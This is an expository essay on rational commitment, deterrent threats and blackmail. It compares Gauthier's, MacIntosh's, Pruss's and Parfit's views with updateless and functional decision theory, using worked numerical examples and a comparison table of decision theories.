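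To defend this choice, McClennen had to reject separability, the principle that an agent's best choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. Jaffray shows how resolute choice violates this principle. Suppose the first option now pays nothing and that, after tails, the alternative to red is black instead of yellow. The best plan at the start is then to bet on red in either case, so a resolute chooser bets on red after heads, whereas in the original tree he would have bet on black, even though his options after heads are the same in both trees. For a defender, separability means that after an attack only the −60 and the −100 matter. A resolute defender also counts the peaceful outcomes that its plan made more likely, even though they can no longer happen.

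The urn example gives the defender only limited support. There, the resolute chooser ends up better off than the sophisticated one whatever happens, but a resolute defender who is attacked ends up worse off than an uncommitted one after the same attack. The two conflicts also have different causes. Jaffray notes that people who maximise expected utility and update their probabilities in the standard way do not change their minds about such plans, so the urn chooser's conflict comes from a dislike of unknown chances. The defender does maximise expected utility, and faces a conflict because its plan affects the chance of an attack.

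Jaffray also questions whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible, since it requires people to act on decisions they may no longer think best. McClennen described it as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves", but a future self may have no reason to cooperate. Jaffray observes in its favour that the successive selves of one person share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. He also considers a weaker arrangement, in which each self rules out only choices that cannot belong to any undominated plan, meaning a plan that no other plan equals or beats whatever happens. This stops the person from paying to return to an earlier position, but it can still leave him with a plan that is worse than another in every case, and avoiding that requires more cooperation.

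Cooperation is particularly hard to explain in the deterrence case. People usually cooperate because each gains something. After an attack, the defender's present self loses 40 by keeping to the plan, and only its earlier self, which did not know that deterrence would fail, expected to benefit. The defender may still care about being an agent that keeps to its plans, but then retaliating gives it something it wants, and the numbers in the example no longer include everything it values.

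### Changing what the agent wants

MacIntosh agreed with Gauthier that it can be rational both to intend to retaliate and to do so. But he thought Gauthier was wrong to assume that the defender's preferences stay fixed. He argued that if having different preferences would serve the defender's current ones, it is rational for those preferences to change.

In the example, the defender could swap the values of its last two outcomes, so that being attacked and retaliating counts as −60 and being attacked without retaliating counts as −100. This change is worth making by its old preferences because it raises the expected value from −30 to −10. After the change, the defender prefers to retaliate if attacked. It then does what it most prefers at each stage and no longer has to intend something it thinks irrational.

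To avoid the conflict between desires that Lewis had pointed out, MacIntosh proposed that the defender change its whole order of preferences so that, after an attack, it prefers retaliation above all else. The defender can still want to minimise every harm except those it must inflict to carry out a threat it made to deter. It would still have no reason to retaliate against an enemy whom threats could never have influenced.

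These new preferences also avoid the reversion problem, since going back to the old ones would prevent the retaliation the defender now wants. MacIntosh could think of an odd exception, in which someone offers to retaliate on the defender's behalf if it becomes a pacifist. The defender would then have a reason to become one.

MacIntosh argues that you can sometimes satisfy a desire by giving it up. He imagines someone who will give you a thing you want only if you come to want not to have it. If you wanted only to own the thing, and not also to enjoy owning it, he thinks you should change your desire. People who make wills also want something they won't be there to enjoy. Similarly, the defender originally wanted peace, and changing its preferences makes peace more likely.

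A more serious difficulty is how the defender could make the change. MacIntosh thinks it should use a hypnotist or a suitable pill if one were available. But he claims that a fully rational agent would need neither, because its desires would change automatically when changing them became useful. He compares this to the way beliefs change in response to evidence, and the way someone who wants an end comes to want the means. Neither comparison fits very well. Evidence bears on whether a belief is true, not on whether it would be useful to hold it. And a person who comes to want the means still wants the end, while the defender must come to prefer an outcome that it originally ranked last.

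MacIntosh expected many philosophers to call such a change bad faith. He replied that theories which forbid it contradict themselves, because they imply both that the defender should arrange to have the intention, since this would serve its aims, and that it should not, since the intention is irrational. Lewis and Parfit, who judge the two acts separately, would deny that this is a contradiction.

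In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, Pruss (2015) proposed a simpler model in which a commitment makes breaking it worse for the agent but leaves the value of keeping it unchanged. He did not want to add a reward for keeping commitments, because people would then have a reason to promise things they would do anyway, such as eating breakfast. He imagined an agent who can choose to make any outcome worse for himself but never better, like someone who builds robots that will punish him in certain situations.

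Suppose a blackmail victim would lose 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. Before any threat, the victim lowers the value of paying by 100. Paying is now worth −110 and refusing −100, so the victim will refuse. A blackmailer who can predict this, and who makes threats only when he expects payment, leaves the victim alone. If a threat comes anyway, the victim would like to restore the original value of paying but cannot. It could still make itself pay by lowering the value of refusing below −110, but it would then end up with −110 instead of −100. The victim therefore keeps the commitment and refuses, so it never incurs the added penalty for paying.

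The result depends on the rule that values can only go down. In the comments on Pruss's post, Heath White suggested that guilt and other people's disapproval can impose such penalties. Pruss thought that breaking a commitment might make someone's life go worse, whatever he feels about it. If so, the penalty is real even for an agent who would like to be rid of it. But an agent who cares only about minimising harm does not have the power to penalise itself merely because that power would be useful. It would need a robot, or something else outside its control, to punish it.

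MacIntosh and Pruss both change the case so that the puzzle no longer arises. MacIntosh's defender wants to retaliate, and Pruss's victim would lose more by paying than by refusing, so each can justify following through by the act-level standard. If a defender is attacked while it still has its old preferences and faces no penalty for holding back, retaliating still makes it 40 worse off, and neither model gives it a reason to retaliate.

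## The view that a commitment binds only while the policy pays overall

In 1994, Gauthier weakened his earlier view and proposed that a commitment binds only while the agent can expect to do better with it than with no commitment at all. Parfit's castaway example shows why he had to weaken his view and how hard it was for him to weaken it by the right amount.

### Your Fatal Threat

In a case Parfit calls Your Fatal Threat, two people share a desert island, and each can see what the other really intends. The first becomes a threat-fulfiller, who hopes to make the second his slave by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The second can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone disposed to refuse every threat whatever the consequences. He manages to acquire this disposition, and can reasonably expect it to be best for him because the first can see that he has it. Then the first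 has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both to pieces unless the second hands over a coconut.

Parfit uses the case to test three principles:

- **A.** It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it because one reasonably believed that it would make one's life go better.
- **B.** It is rational to act on a disposition if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better.
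- **C.** It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it now is making one's life go better.

Principle A implies that the castaway should keep the coconut and die, because he had good reason to become a threat-ignorer. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later moved to principle B, under which the castaway need not ignore the fatal threat, because once it arrives he no longer has reason to believe that becoming a threat-ignorer made his life go better. In Parfit's view, the change did little damage to Gauthier's moral theory, because most of the moral constraints that Gauthier wanted to defend would also satisfy principle B.

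Parfit then supposed that the castaway would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because he would have obeyed a fatal order. In this case, becoming a threat-ignorer made his life go better even if it kills him today, so principle B again implies that he should keep the coconut. Parfit saw some appeal in this reasoning about promises, since someone who has gained from being trustworthy may think it rational to stay trustworthy when it becomes a burden. But he saw no reason for the castaway to die merely because the disposition once saved his life. To rule out the reply that death is no worse than slavery, he added that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the castaway will soon be free if he gives up the coconut.

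Parfit argued that even Gauthier must now want the castaway to lose his disposition to ignore threats. Anyone would benefit from a further disposition to drop other dispositions when they become disastrous, so on Gauthier's theory it would be rational to act on that further disposition. And if it is irrational for the castaway to remain a threat-ignorer, it is hard to see why it must still be rational for him to act as one.

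He might have avoided the trouble by becoming a threat-ignorer who makes an exception for disastrous threats. Gauthier had already pointed out that any such exception might make the disposition less valuable in advance. A companion who knew about the exception could exploit it by making his threats disastrous enough.

Principle C lets the castaway hand over the coconut, but it undermines Gauthier's defence of promise-keeping. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating agreements, because others would otherwise exclude them, but it may no longer help them when the time comes to keep their word. Gauthier's argument may still apply when a person is keeping one agreement while negotiating the next. But if someone can break a promise quickly and in secret, he would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it, and Principle C implies that breaking it would be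 rational.

Gauthier might have replied that a trustworthy person cannot drop the disposition at will. Parfit thought this would not help. If the castaway cannot bring himself to part with the coconut, the strength of his disposition may excuse him from some kinds of criticism, but it does not make his death a rational choice.

### Which assurances to keep

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier looked for a rule that would bind people who had gained from an assurance without binding them to every disastrous commitment. His rule is close to principle B, but he applied it first to single commitments.

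His main example, adapted from Hume, concerns a farmer whose crops will be ready next week and a neighbour whose crops will be ready a week later. Each does better if they harvest together. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return, and he is a good judge of sincerity. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he does not care about the neighbour. Once the neighbour has helped him, the farmer would only make himself worse off by returning the help. But he would still be better off than if he had harvested alone.

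Gauthier began with the idea that an agent's acts should be "intentionally compatible" with what the agent has already done. An act is compatible with an earlier one if the agent could have performed the earlier act while intending the later one. The farmer could not have given a sincere assurance while intending to break it, so breaking it is incompatible with having given it.

This rule is too strict. Suppose a woman sincerely promises to meet a friend tomorrow, come what may, but has forgotten that she needs the time to prepare for a very important interview. If the friend would suffer only a minor inconvenience, Gauthier thought it clearly rational for her to break the promise. He therefore considered a rule that an agent's acts must be compatible only with its earlier rational acts. But that rule is too lax. A buyer who offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50 has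 not made the best possible offer. He could refuse to pay after receiving the object, on the grounds that his offer was irrational. An owner who knew the buyer thought this way would not deal with him.

The two cases differ in how the agent would have fared without any assurance. The woman would have done better to promise nothing. The buyer might have done better to offer less, but if the object is worth $100 to him, he would not have done better to offer nothing. Gauthier called an assurance foolish if keeping it leaves the agent worse off than giving none, and built his test on this comparison. The agent works out two expectations:

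1. how well its life will go if it now does the best act compatible with its commitment;
2. how well its life would have gone if it had never committed itself.

If the first is at least as good as the second, the agent should keep the commitment. If the first is worse, the agent should do whatever will now have the best results. That might still mean keeping its word, for instance if breaking it would badly damage its reputation.

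The farmer compares returning the neighbour's help with having harvested alone. The comparison excludes accepting help and then leaving for Florida, although that would be best for him. Since returning the help leaves him better off than harvesting alone would have, he should return it. The neighbour can work this out too, so the farmer can give a sincere assurance and the neighbour has reason to believe him.

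MacIntosh had raised the reversion problem against Gauthier's 1984 theory. He argued that it remains because the farmer's desires have not changed and still favour leaving once the neighbour has helped. Gauthier's rule excludes an intention to leave, because that intention is incompatible with an assurance that still passes the test.

The test can also release people who have received what they bargained for. An anonymous referee asked Gauthier about an assurance that brings the expected benefit but has an unexpected side effect that leaves the agent worse off than if it had given no assurance. The benefit still outweighs the burden of keeping the assurance, but the test implies that the agent may break it. Gauthier thought his later account of policies could deal with this problem but left the details for another occasion.

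### Why a single failed threat does not bind

To show how threats differ from assurances, Gauthier described two farms on the same lane. The farmers have always shared the upkeep of the stretch between the nearer farm and the public road. The further farmer now proposes to stop contributing because he expects the nearer farmer to maintain it anyway. The nearer farmer threatens to let the lane decay if he stops.

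Suppose the neighbour stops anyway. If the farmer carries out the threat, he has no usable lane. If he doesn't, he maintains the lane by himself, which he prefers and would also be doing if he had never made the threat. Carrying out the threat therefore leaves him worse off than never having made it, and fails the test. He can foresee this, so if he is rational he cannot sincerely make the threat.

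The same reasoning applies to nearly all single threats. An agent has to carry out a threat only after the threat has failed, so unlike an agent honouring an assurance that worked, it has received no benefit to offset its loss. Gauthier allowed an exception where the agent had misjudged the losses involved and turned out to lose less by carrying out the threat than by giving way.

On Gauthier's 1984 theory, the farmer would carry out the threat if it had been worth making at the time. Gauthier later objected that this ignores what the farmer has since learned. He believed the threat was his best course when he made it, and now he knows it was not. This is so even if he thought the threat would probably fail, and made it because success would bring a great benefit and failure only a small loss. The farmer whose neighbour has helped with the harvest has learned nothing of this kind, because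 his assurance did what he hoped.

Gauthier accepted that the farmer's original estimate of the odds might have been reasonable, but he argued that an agent's reasons must relate to its aims as it can judge them when it acts. A defender of the 1984 view can reply that the farmer knew about this possible loss and accepted it as part of a good gamble. The two sides agree about the odds and the outcome but disagree about whether a foreseen loss can release the agent from the plan.

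### An assurance that turns out badly

Gauthier recognised that his new test would exclude some assurances that are well worth giving. Suppose a farmer will end up with a value of 5 if he gets no help. If his neighbour helps him and he returns the help, he has a 0.8 chance of ending up with 8 and a 0.2 chance of ending up with 0. He learns which it will be after the neighbour has helped, but before he has to respond. If he accepts help and does not return it, he ends up with 10 in either case. The neighbour gets 9 if he doesn't help, 10 if he helps and the farmer returns the help, and 0 if he helps and the farmer doesn't return it.

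Before anything happens, giving and honouring an assurance has an expected value for the farmer of

(0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 0) = 6.4,

which is better than 5. If he is lucky, keeping his word gives him 8, so he passes the test. If he is unlucky, keeping it gives him 0, and he would have had 5 without the assurance. He then fails the test and should not return the help.

The farmer can therefore sincerely promise only that he will return the help if he is lucky. With that promise, the neighbour's expected value from helping is (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8, which is less than the 9 he gets by not helping. An unconditional assurance would raise it to 10, but the farmer cannot give one, so each harvests alone. The farmer gets 5 instead of an expected 6.4, and the neighbour gets 9 instead of 10.

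MacIntosh gives a similar example based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another person will make it 80 per cent likely that he cooperates first if you make it certain that you will cooperate second. If he defects anyway, you will have to cooperate knowing that he has defected. MacIntosh observes that this commitment is called an assurance but has the structure of a threat, because you may have to carry it out at a loss after failing to get the benefit you made it for.

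### Threats that belong to a policy

The result changes if a threat or assurance is one of many. Gauthier described a firm with a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating may do the firm more harm than good on a particular occasion, even counting the effect on its reputation. But if the policy has benefited the firm overall, the firm is still better off retaliating this time than it would have been without the policy.

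For Gauthier, someone who makes a single threat compares carrying it out with never having made it. Someone with a policy was committed to making the threat as well as to carrying it out, so they compare carrying it out with never having had the policy. The threat passes because the agent can then count the benefits that it "has gained, or may expect to gain" from all the other occasions on which the policy applies.

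A policy can justify a risky assurance in the same way. If the farmer gives such an assurance every year, then compared with harvesting alone, he gains 3 in each lucky year and loses 5 in each unlucky one. After two lucky years he has gained 6, so he can keep his word in an unlucky third year and still be 1 ahead.

Gauthier mentioned only briefly that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to someone who makes them. He suspected that fully rational people would have no use for threats, and that threat policies make sense mainly when some of the other people involved are less than fully rational. But his test applies equally to a policy of refusing blackmail and a policy of retaliating against price cuts.

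### The test applied to the refuser

In the worked example, an agent without a refusal policy gives in to every threat and expects to lose 5 a year, while an agent with one loses 100 for each threat it receives.

Suppose the refuser receives its first threat in year *t*. If it refuses, it will have lost 100 under the policy so far. Without the policy, it would have expected to lose 5*t*. Counting only results so far, the refuser breaks even if the threat comes in year 20 and is ahead only if it comes later. If the threat comes in year 5, the refuser would lose 100 by refusing and the policy has saved it only 25, so it should pay.

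But Gauthier also counts benefits that the agent can still expect. In each later year, the policy saves it an expected 3. If the agent has *n* years left after this one, refusing passes the test when

5*t* + 3*n* ≥ 100.

For an agent with fifty years in all, the sums are as follows.

| Year of the first threat | Saved so far | Expected later saving | Total to set against 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 147 | 152 |
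| 10 | 50 | 120 | 170 |
| 20 | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| 40 | 200 | 30 | 230 |

The agent should refuse its first threat whenever it comes. If the agent had only twenty years in total, it would fail the test in every year except the last, when it would just break even.

In an act-level calculation, the agent can count the later savings only if paying now would cause it to lose them. Gauthier's test compares the whole policy with having no policy, so the agent can count those savings even if nobody will ever learn what it did today. Under this test, it should refuse even though paying would save it 90 and change nothing else.

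Refusing a second threat is harder to justify. If the agent refuses one threat in year 10 and receives another in year 11, it will lose 200 by refusing both. The policy's benefits total only 172, with 55 from the years so far and 117 from the thirty-nine still to come. The policy therefore fails the test, and the agent should pay.

This matters even for the first threat if blackmailers can do the same calculation. They would know that an agent that refused in year 10 would pay in year 11, so they would have no reason to leave it alone. The expected later saving of 120 would then disappear, because it depended entirely on their belief that the agent would go on refusing. The agent would have only 50 to set against the first loss of 100, so it should have paid in year 10 as well. An agent that considered only past gains and losses would have this problem from the start, because blackmailers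 would expect it to pay in the first year and it would never build up any savings to justify a refusal. Gauthier's policy therefore works best when other people know that the agent generally refuses but cannot track exactly how much it has lost by refusing.

### Apocalyptic threats

Gauthier called a threat apocalyptic if its failure would require the agent to bring utter disaster on itself. Making such a threat may have the highest expected value of the agent's options, because the chance of failure is so small. But if the threat fails, the agent would lose more by carrying it out than it has gained or can hope to gain from its threat policy. The agent would then do better to give way, and since it can foresee this, it cannot sincerely make the threat. Gauthier concluded that any rational threat policy must exclude such threats. He acknowledged that he had previously failed to recognise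 this limit, which rules out a threat of nuclear retaliation like that of Kavka's superpower N.

Larger numbers in the worked example show the effect. Suppose a refused blackmailer does harm worth 10,000, but a known refuser has only a 0.0001 chance of receiving a threat in any year. The refuser's expected loss is 1 a year, while a yielder's is still 5. Before any threat comes, this policy is even better than the original one. Over eighty years it reduces the expected loss by 320, and the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of ever having to refuse anyone.

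If a threat does come, however, the policy will have saved the agent at most 400 in those eighty years. Counting only past savings, it would take two thousand years to save 10,000. No human lives long enough to pass the test, so a refuser who accepted it would pay the blackmailer. And if blackmailers can see that the refuser accepts the test, the refuser will never get the protection that made the policy attractive.

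Gauthier admitted that, on his account, a rational agent cannot make a sincere apocalyptic threat even when it needs to make one to avoid a serious misfortune. It might also be unable to give an unconditional assurance that would benefit it greatly. He had hoped to describe a way of deliberating that would always serve an agent's aims, but he decided that none could exist, because what looks best before a threat is made may not look best after it has failed. His 1984 theory let the agent make the threat, but only by requiring it to continue on a course that it could see was leading to disaster.

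MacIntosh objected that the new theory saves the agent from a very unlikely disaster by exposing the agent to one that is certain or nearly so, because in his deterrence example the enemy will attack if there is no threat. He suggested that Gauthier had earlier chosen commitments to maximise expected utility, but now chose them to make the worst possible outcome as mild as possible.

MacIntosh also questioned the line that Gauthier drew between assurances and threats. Someone who honours an assurance also gives up an advantage, since he could do better by breaking it. He is still better off than if he had never given the assurance, while someone who carries out a failed threat is not better off for having made it. But an agent that makes no threat gives up a very good chance of its best outcome. MacIntosh could not see why regret over a failed threat should be decisive when other regrets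 are acceptable, since expected utility is the usual way to weigh such things. He found intuitions on both sides and thought that they did not settle which of Gauthier's theories was better, so he relied instead on his charge that such theories contradict themselves.

An exception for enormous harms creates another difficulty. The fifty-year refuser never has more than 250 to weigh against a loss, so it should give in to anyone who can threaten it with a harm of 300. A blackmailer who knows this will make the larger threat if he can. Gauthier says of the castaway that an exception may reduce the value of ignoring threats, and this also applies to his own exception for apocalyptic threats.

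### Whether a chance of benefit is itself a benefit

Finkelstein (2013), in *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk*, groups Gauthier's account with other pragmatic theories, under which the test of an intention or plan is whether agents fare better by acting on it. She finds these theories attractive but argues that any plan involving risk is hard to justify under them. Gauthier had noticed this difficulty in the case of deterrent threats, and she argues that it also arises for risky assurances. Gauthier's own farmer, who ends up with 0 after accepting a gamble with an expected payoff of 6.4, is an example.

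Finkelstein then explores whether such theories could overcome this problem by adopting what she calls the Chance Benefit Thesis, that a chance of benefit is itself a benefit. If so, the unlucky farmer did benefit from giving his word, because he would not otherwise have had a 0.8 chance of ending up with 8. A defender whose threat has failed could similarly say that the threat lowered its risk of attack, even though the attack came.

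For this to help the farmer, the chance must still be worth at least 5 to him after he has lost it, because he has 0 and would have had 5 without the assurance. Its expected value beforehand was 6.4, so he passes the test if he may still count all of that. But then a lucky farmer would seem to have 8 from the harvest and another 6.4 from having been likely to get it, which counts the same benefit twice. One could avoid this by counting only the chance and ignoring the outcome, but the farmer would then always compare 6.4 with 5, which is the test Gauthier gave up in 1994. Apocalyptic threats would also pass that test if the odds had been good enough.

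A more modest version would count only what the agent enjoyed while the chance lasted. A lottery ticket has some value before the draw, since its owner could sell it, but a losing ticket is worthless afterwards. Similarly, someone who has lived for years with little fear of blackmail has already benefited, and a later threat does not undo that. How much this adds depends on how much the person dislikes risk. For the refuser who faces a harm of 10,000 at the end of eighty years, the policy has saved at most 400, so the peace of mind would have to be worth at least another 9,600 for the policy to break even.

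## The view that one should choose as if the threat had not yet been made

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent should judge its policy by the odds it faced before any threat came, and then act on the best policy whatever has happened since. If an agent expects to lose 1 a year by refusing threats and 5 by yielding to them, it should refuse even a blackmailer who can do harm worth 10,000. Gauthier, by contrast, would let the agent yield once it had lost more by refusing than its policy could gain. Unlike Kavka and Lewis, Yudkowsky and Soares also think that refusing is itself rational, and that the agent need not have made any commitment beforehand.

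### Acts and policies

The two established theories of choice both lead to paying. In causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act whose effects it expects to be best, and treats whatever the act cannot affect, such as the arrival of a letter, as fixed. In evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act it would most like to learn it will perform. This can favor an act because it is a sign of something good, even if the act does not help cause that good thing.

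Evidential and causal decision theory give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking only the opaque box is good evidence that the million is there, so evidential decision theory favours taking one box. Taking both yields an extra $1,000 whatever the predictor has done, so causal decision theory favours taking both.

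If both boxes are transparent, the two theories agree that the agent should take both, because it can already see whether the million is there. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, calculate that an agent who reasons this way can expect to win $11,000, while one that had bound itself to take only the million whenever it was there could expect $990,010. Followers of either theory would therefore want to bind themselves before the predictor examined them. A blackmail letter puts an agent in the same position as a transparent box does, because it reveals what the predictor has already done.

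Soares and Fallenstein propose that the agent should choose among policies instead of acts. A policy assigns an act to each possible observation. The agent compares every possible policy, picks the one with the best expected results without taking account of what it has seen, and then does what that policy prescribes for its actual observation. Soares and Fallenstein call this updateless choice because the agent selects its policy before updating its beliefs. They trace the idea to a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai and also name Gauthier's 1994 paper as a forerunner. In their stock-market example, the agent reasons that the best policy is to refuse if the virus appears, sees that it has appeared, and refuses.

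Defenders of this view argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing as if the threat had not yet been made. Doing whatever looks best after each observation is itself a policy, so the agent can adopt it whenever it is the best one. An agent that always updates on its observations before choosing can follow only that policy. Unlike resolute choice, this method does not require the agent to have made a plan. The agent acts on the plan it would have made if it had considered the matter in time.

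### Mechanical blackmail

*Functional Decision Theory* applies this idea to a blackmailer who has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, sends the agent a letter and then publishes the information unless the agent pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and the blackmailer cannot stop the program once it is running. She can predict the agent perfectly, and because she wants the money but does not want to incriminate herself, she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the letter.

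A causal decision theorist who receives the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. An evidential decision theorist also pays, because the letter has already settled whether the program is running. The blackmailer can foresee that both will pay, and so knows that it is safe to blackmail either of them.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, the agent treats its choice as the output of a decision function, a fixed rule that turns its beliefs, aims and observations into an act, and asks which output would have the best results. The blackmailer has worked out what this same function yields, so the output affects both her forecast and the agent's response. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer to a sum while the other's answer stays the same. They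 call this relation subjunctive dependence. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of the theory, gives the example of a person who predicts that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42. The person does not cause the calculator's answer, but the prediction and the answer depend on the same function.

With the letter in its hand, the agent compares two possibilities:

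- **The function yields "pay".** The blackmailer foresees this and almost certainly runs the program. The agent loses $1,000.
- **The function yields "refuse".** The blackmailer foresees this and almost certainly does not run the program. The agent loses nothing.

The second is better, so the agent refuses. It reached this conclusion by imagining a world in which it never received the letter it is holding.

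Although the agent may seem to ignore evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it uses the letter to identify which of its function's outputs it is now settling. If no letter had come, it would have been settling what to do without one. But it does not assume that the letter would have come whatever it did, because in this story that is false. They also answer the charge that the agent is deluded in thinking it can control the past or alter mathematics. They say that a causal decision theorist in a deterministic world also compares several acts, only one of which can happen. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects to imagining impossible things at all, but it doesn't settle whether the things the agent imagines to be different should include the letter's arrival.

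Yudkowsky and Soares claim as a further advantage that an agent that follows their theory has no use for a device that forces it to refuse, and does not wish, on reading the letter, that it followed another theory. They say a causal decision theorist would pay for such a device beforehand, then want to be rid of it once the letter came.

### A predictor that makes mistakes

If the blackmailer's predictions are perfect, no refuser receives a letter, so nobody has to refuse at a loss. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. A payer always receives the letter and loses $1,000, while a refuser loses $1,000,000 with probability 0.0009, an expected loss of $900. Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent should refuse, even though the letter shows that the blackmailer has misjudged the agent.

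In this version she never overlooks a payer, so refusing is the better policy as long as the chance of error is below the price divided by the harm, or 0.1 per cent. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which the agent should pay. This is probably a misprint for 0.11 per cent, since at 0.011 per cent refusing would have an expected cost of only $110.)

A blackmailer may also miss people who would have paid. Suppose she has the same probability *e* of misjudging either kind of agent, and threatens only those she expects to pay. She threatens a payer with probability 1 − *e* and a refuser with probability *e*. If *p* is the price and *h* the harm, refusing has the lower expected cost when

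*e* × *h* < (1 − *e*) × *p*, which is the same as *e* < *p* / (*p* + *h*).

With the price of 10 and the harm of 100 from the worked example, the limit is 10/110, or about 9 per cent.

| Chance of error | Expected cost of paying | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 2 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 5 |
| 9.1% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 20% | 8 | 20 |

This table does not directly settle what an agent who already holds the letter should do. Suppose the blackmailer considers a thousand payers and a thousand refusers, with a 5 per cent chance of error about each. She sends letters to about 950 of the payers, who lose 9,500 in total, and to about fifty of the refusers, who lose 5,000 in total. Refusers do better as a group, but each of the fifty would save 90 by paying, so a causal decision theorist would advise them to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares would tell them that anyone who pays after receiving a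 letter is the sort of agent that usually receives one, and that such agents lose 9.5 on average, while refusers lose 5.

This view does not require refusing every threat. A policy of refusal cannot deter a blackmailer who ignores what his victims would do, so the agent should pay him if that costs less than the threatened harm. A blackmailer might therefore commit himself to ignoring his victims' policies so that they will pay, which starts a race between him and his victims to commit first.

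### Predictions made before the agent could choose

Selecting a policy does not protect an agent that reasons causally about predictions someone has already made. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a case they call Retro Blackmail. In this version of their stock-market story, the researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code. After he gets the copy, but before he decides whether to deploy the virus, the agent has a chance to alter itself so that it will never pay. The researcher knows about this chance and takes it into account.

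Altering itself would protect the agent, because the researcher could work out from the old code that it would do so. But a causal reasoner assumes it can no longer affect the researcher's copy. If the copy shows that the agent will pay, the virus will come anyway, and an agent that has altered itself will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. So the agent leaves itself as it is, and the researcher blackmails it. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent certain that the copy would not alter itself would even pay $49 million to avoid being altered.

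The same reasoning fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A causal reasoner gives its copy a fixed probability *q* of cooperating. It expects 2*q* from cooperating and 2*q* + 1 from defecting, so it defects, and so does the copy. Because the two cannot choose differently, each gets 1 when it could have had 2. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein propose to fix this by supposing that the algorithm's output changes wherever the algorithm runs, including in copies and in a predictor's model. This is the second idea in Dai's theory, and they concede that nobody has given a satisfactory formal account of it.

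### Which idea leads to refusal

MacDermott and colleagues separate these two ideas using causal graphs, in which each event has a node and arrows show which events influence others. Each event also has a second node for the mechanism that governs it, which for a decision is the agent's decision rule. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the rule, and the agent's act depends on both the rule and what the agent sees in the boxes.

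Ordinary causal and evidential decision theorists evaluate an act while taking what they have seen as given. An updateless agent evaluates a rule instead of an act, and does not take the observation as given. MacDermott and colleagues stress that it needs both changes, because once it takes the full box or the letter as given, choosing a rule is usually the same as choosing an act. Whether or not an agent updates on what it has seen, it can reason about evidence, physical causes, or the outputs of algorithms. This gives six theories, which MacDermott and colleagues compare on three problems.

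| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Functional with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional (updateless) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

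The three updateless theories give a different answer from the others in the transparent boxes problem. Mechanical blackmail has the same structure, so an agent who follows an updateless theory will refuse to pay, and one who follows any of the others will pay. Someone can therefore accept the case for refusing without believing anything unusual about causation or mathematics. Only harder cases, such as a causal reasoner facing Retro Blackmail, require the idea that a choice determines an algorithm's output everywhere it runs.

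This matters because the functional theory has what MacDermott and colleagues call an epistemic problem. One could in principle learn the effects of a decision rule by assigning rules to people at random and observing the results, but nobody knows how to find out, by observation or experiment, what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute, since it relies only on correlations.

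Another case from Soares and Fallenstein shows why an evidential reasoner would have to be updateless. An agent faces a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and perfectly predicts the agent's response, asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and he expects payment, or if there is a scandal and he expects refusal. An ordinary evidential reasoner pays on receiving the request, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, though it does nothing to prevent one. Before the request comes, a policy of paying has an expected cost of (0.996 × 100) + (0.004 × 150), or $100.2 million. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of only 0.004 × 150, or $0.6 million, so an updateless evidential reasoner would refuse.

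MacDermott and colleagues also make the prediction depend on the agent's rule, for instance on what it would do if it saw a full box. If the predictor simply forecast whether the agent would take one box, and then showed it the result, a contrary agent could always prove her wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmailer likewise predicts what the agent would do if it received the letter.

### "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table"

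In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explained why he thought Yudkowsky and Soares's theory was wrong and why, as a journal referee, he had not recommended their paper for publication. He imagined someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people's behavior extremely reliably but not infallibly, and the victim is certain he will never face anything similar again. Schwarz thought the victim would be insane not to pay. He considered it irrelevant that people who would refuse to pay seldom receive such threats, because this victim has already received one and can no longer avoid it.

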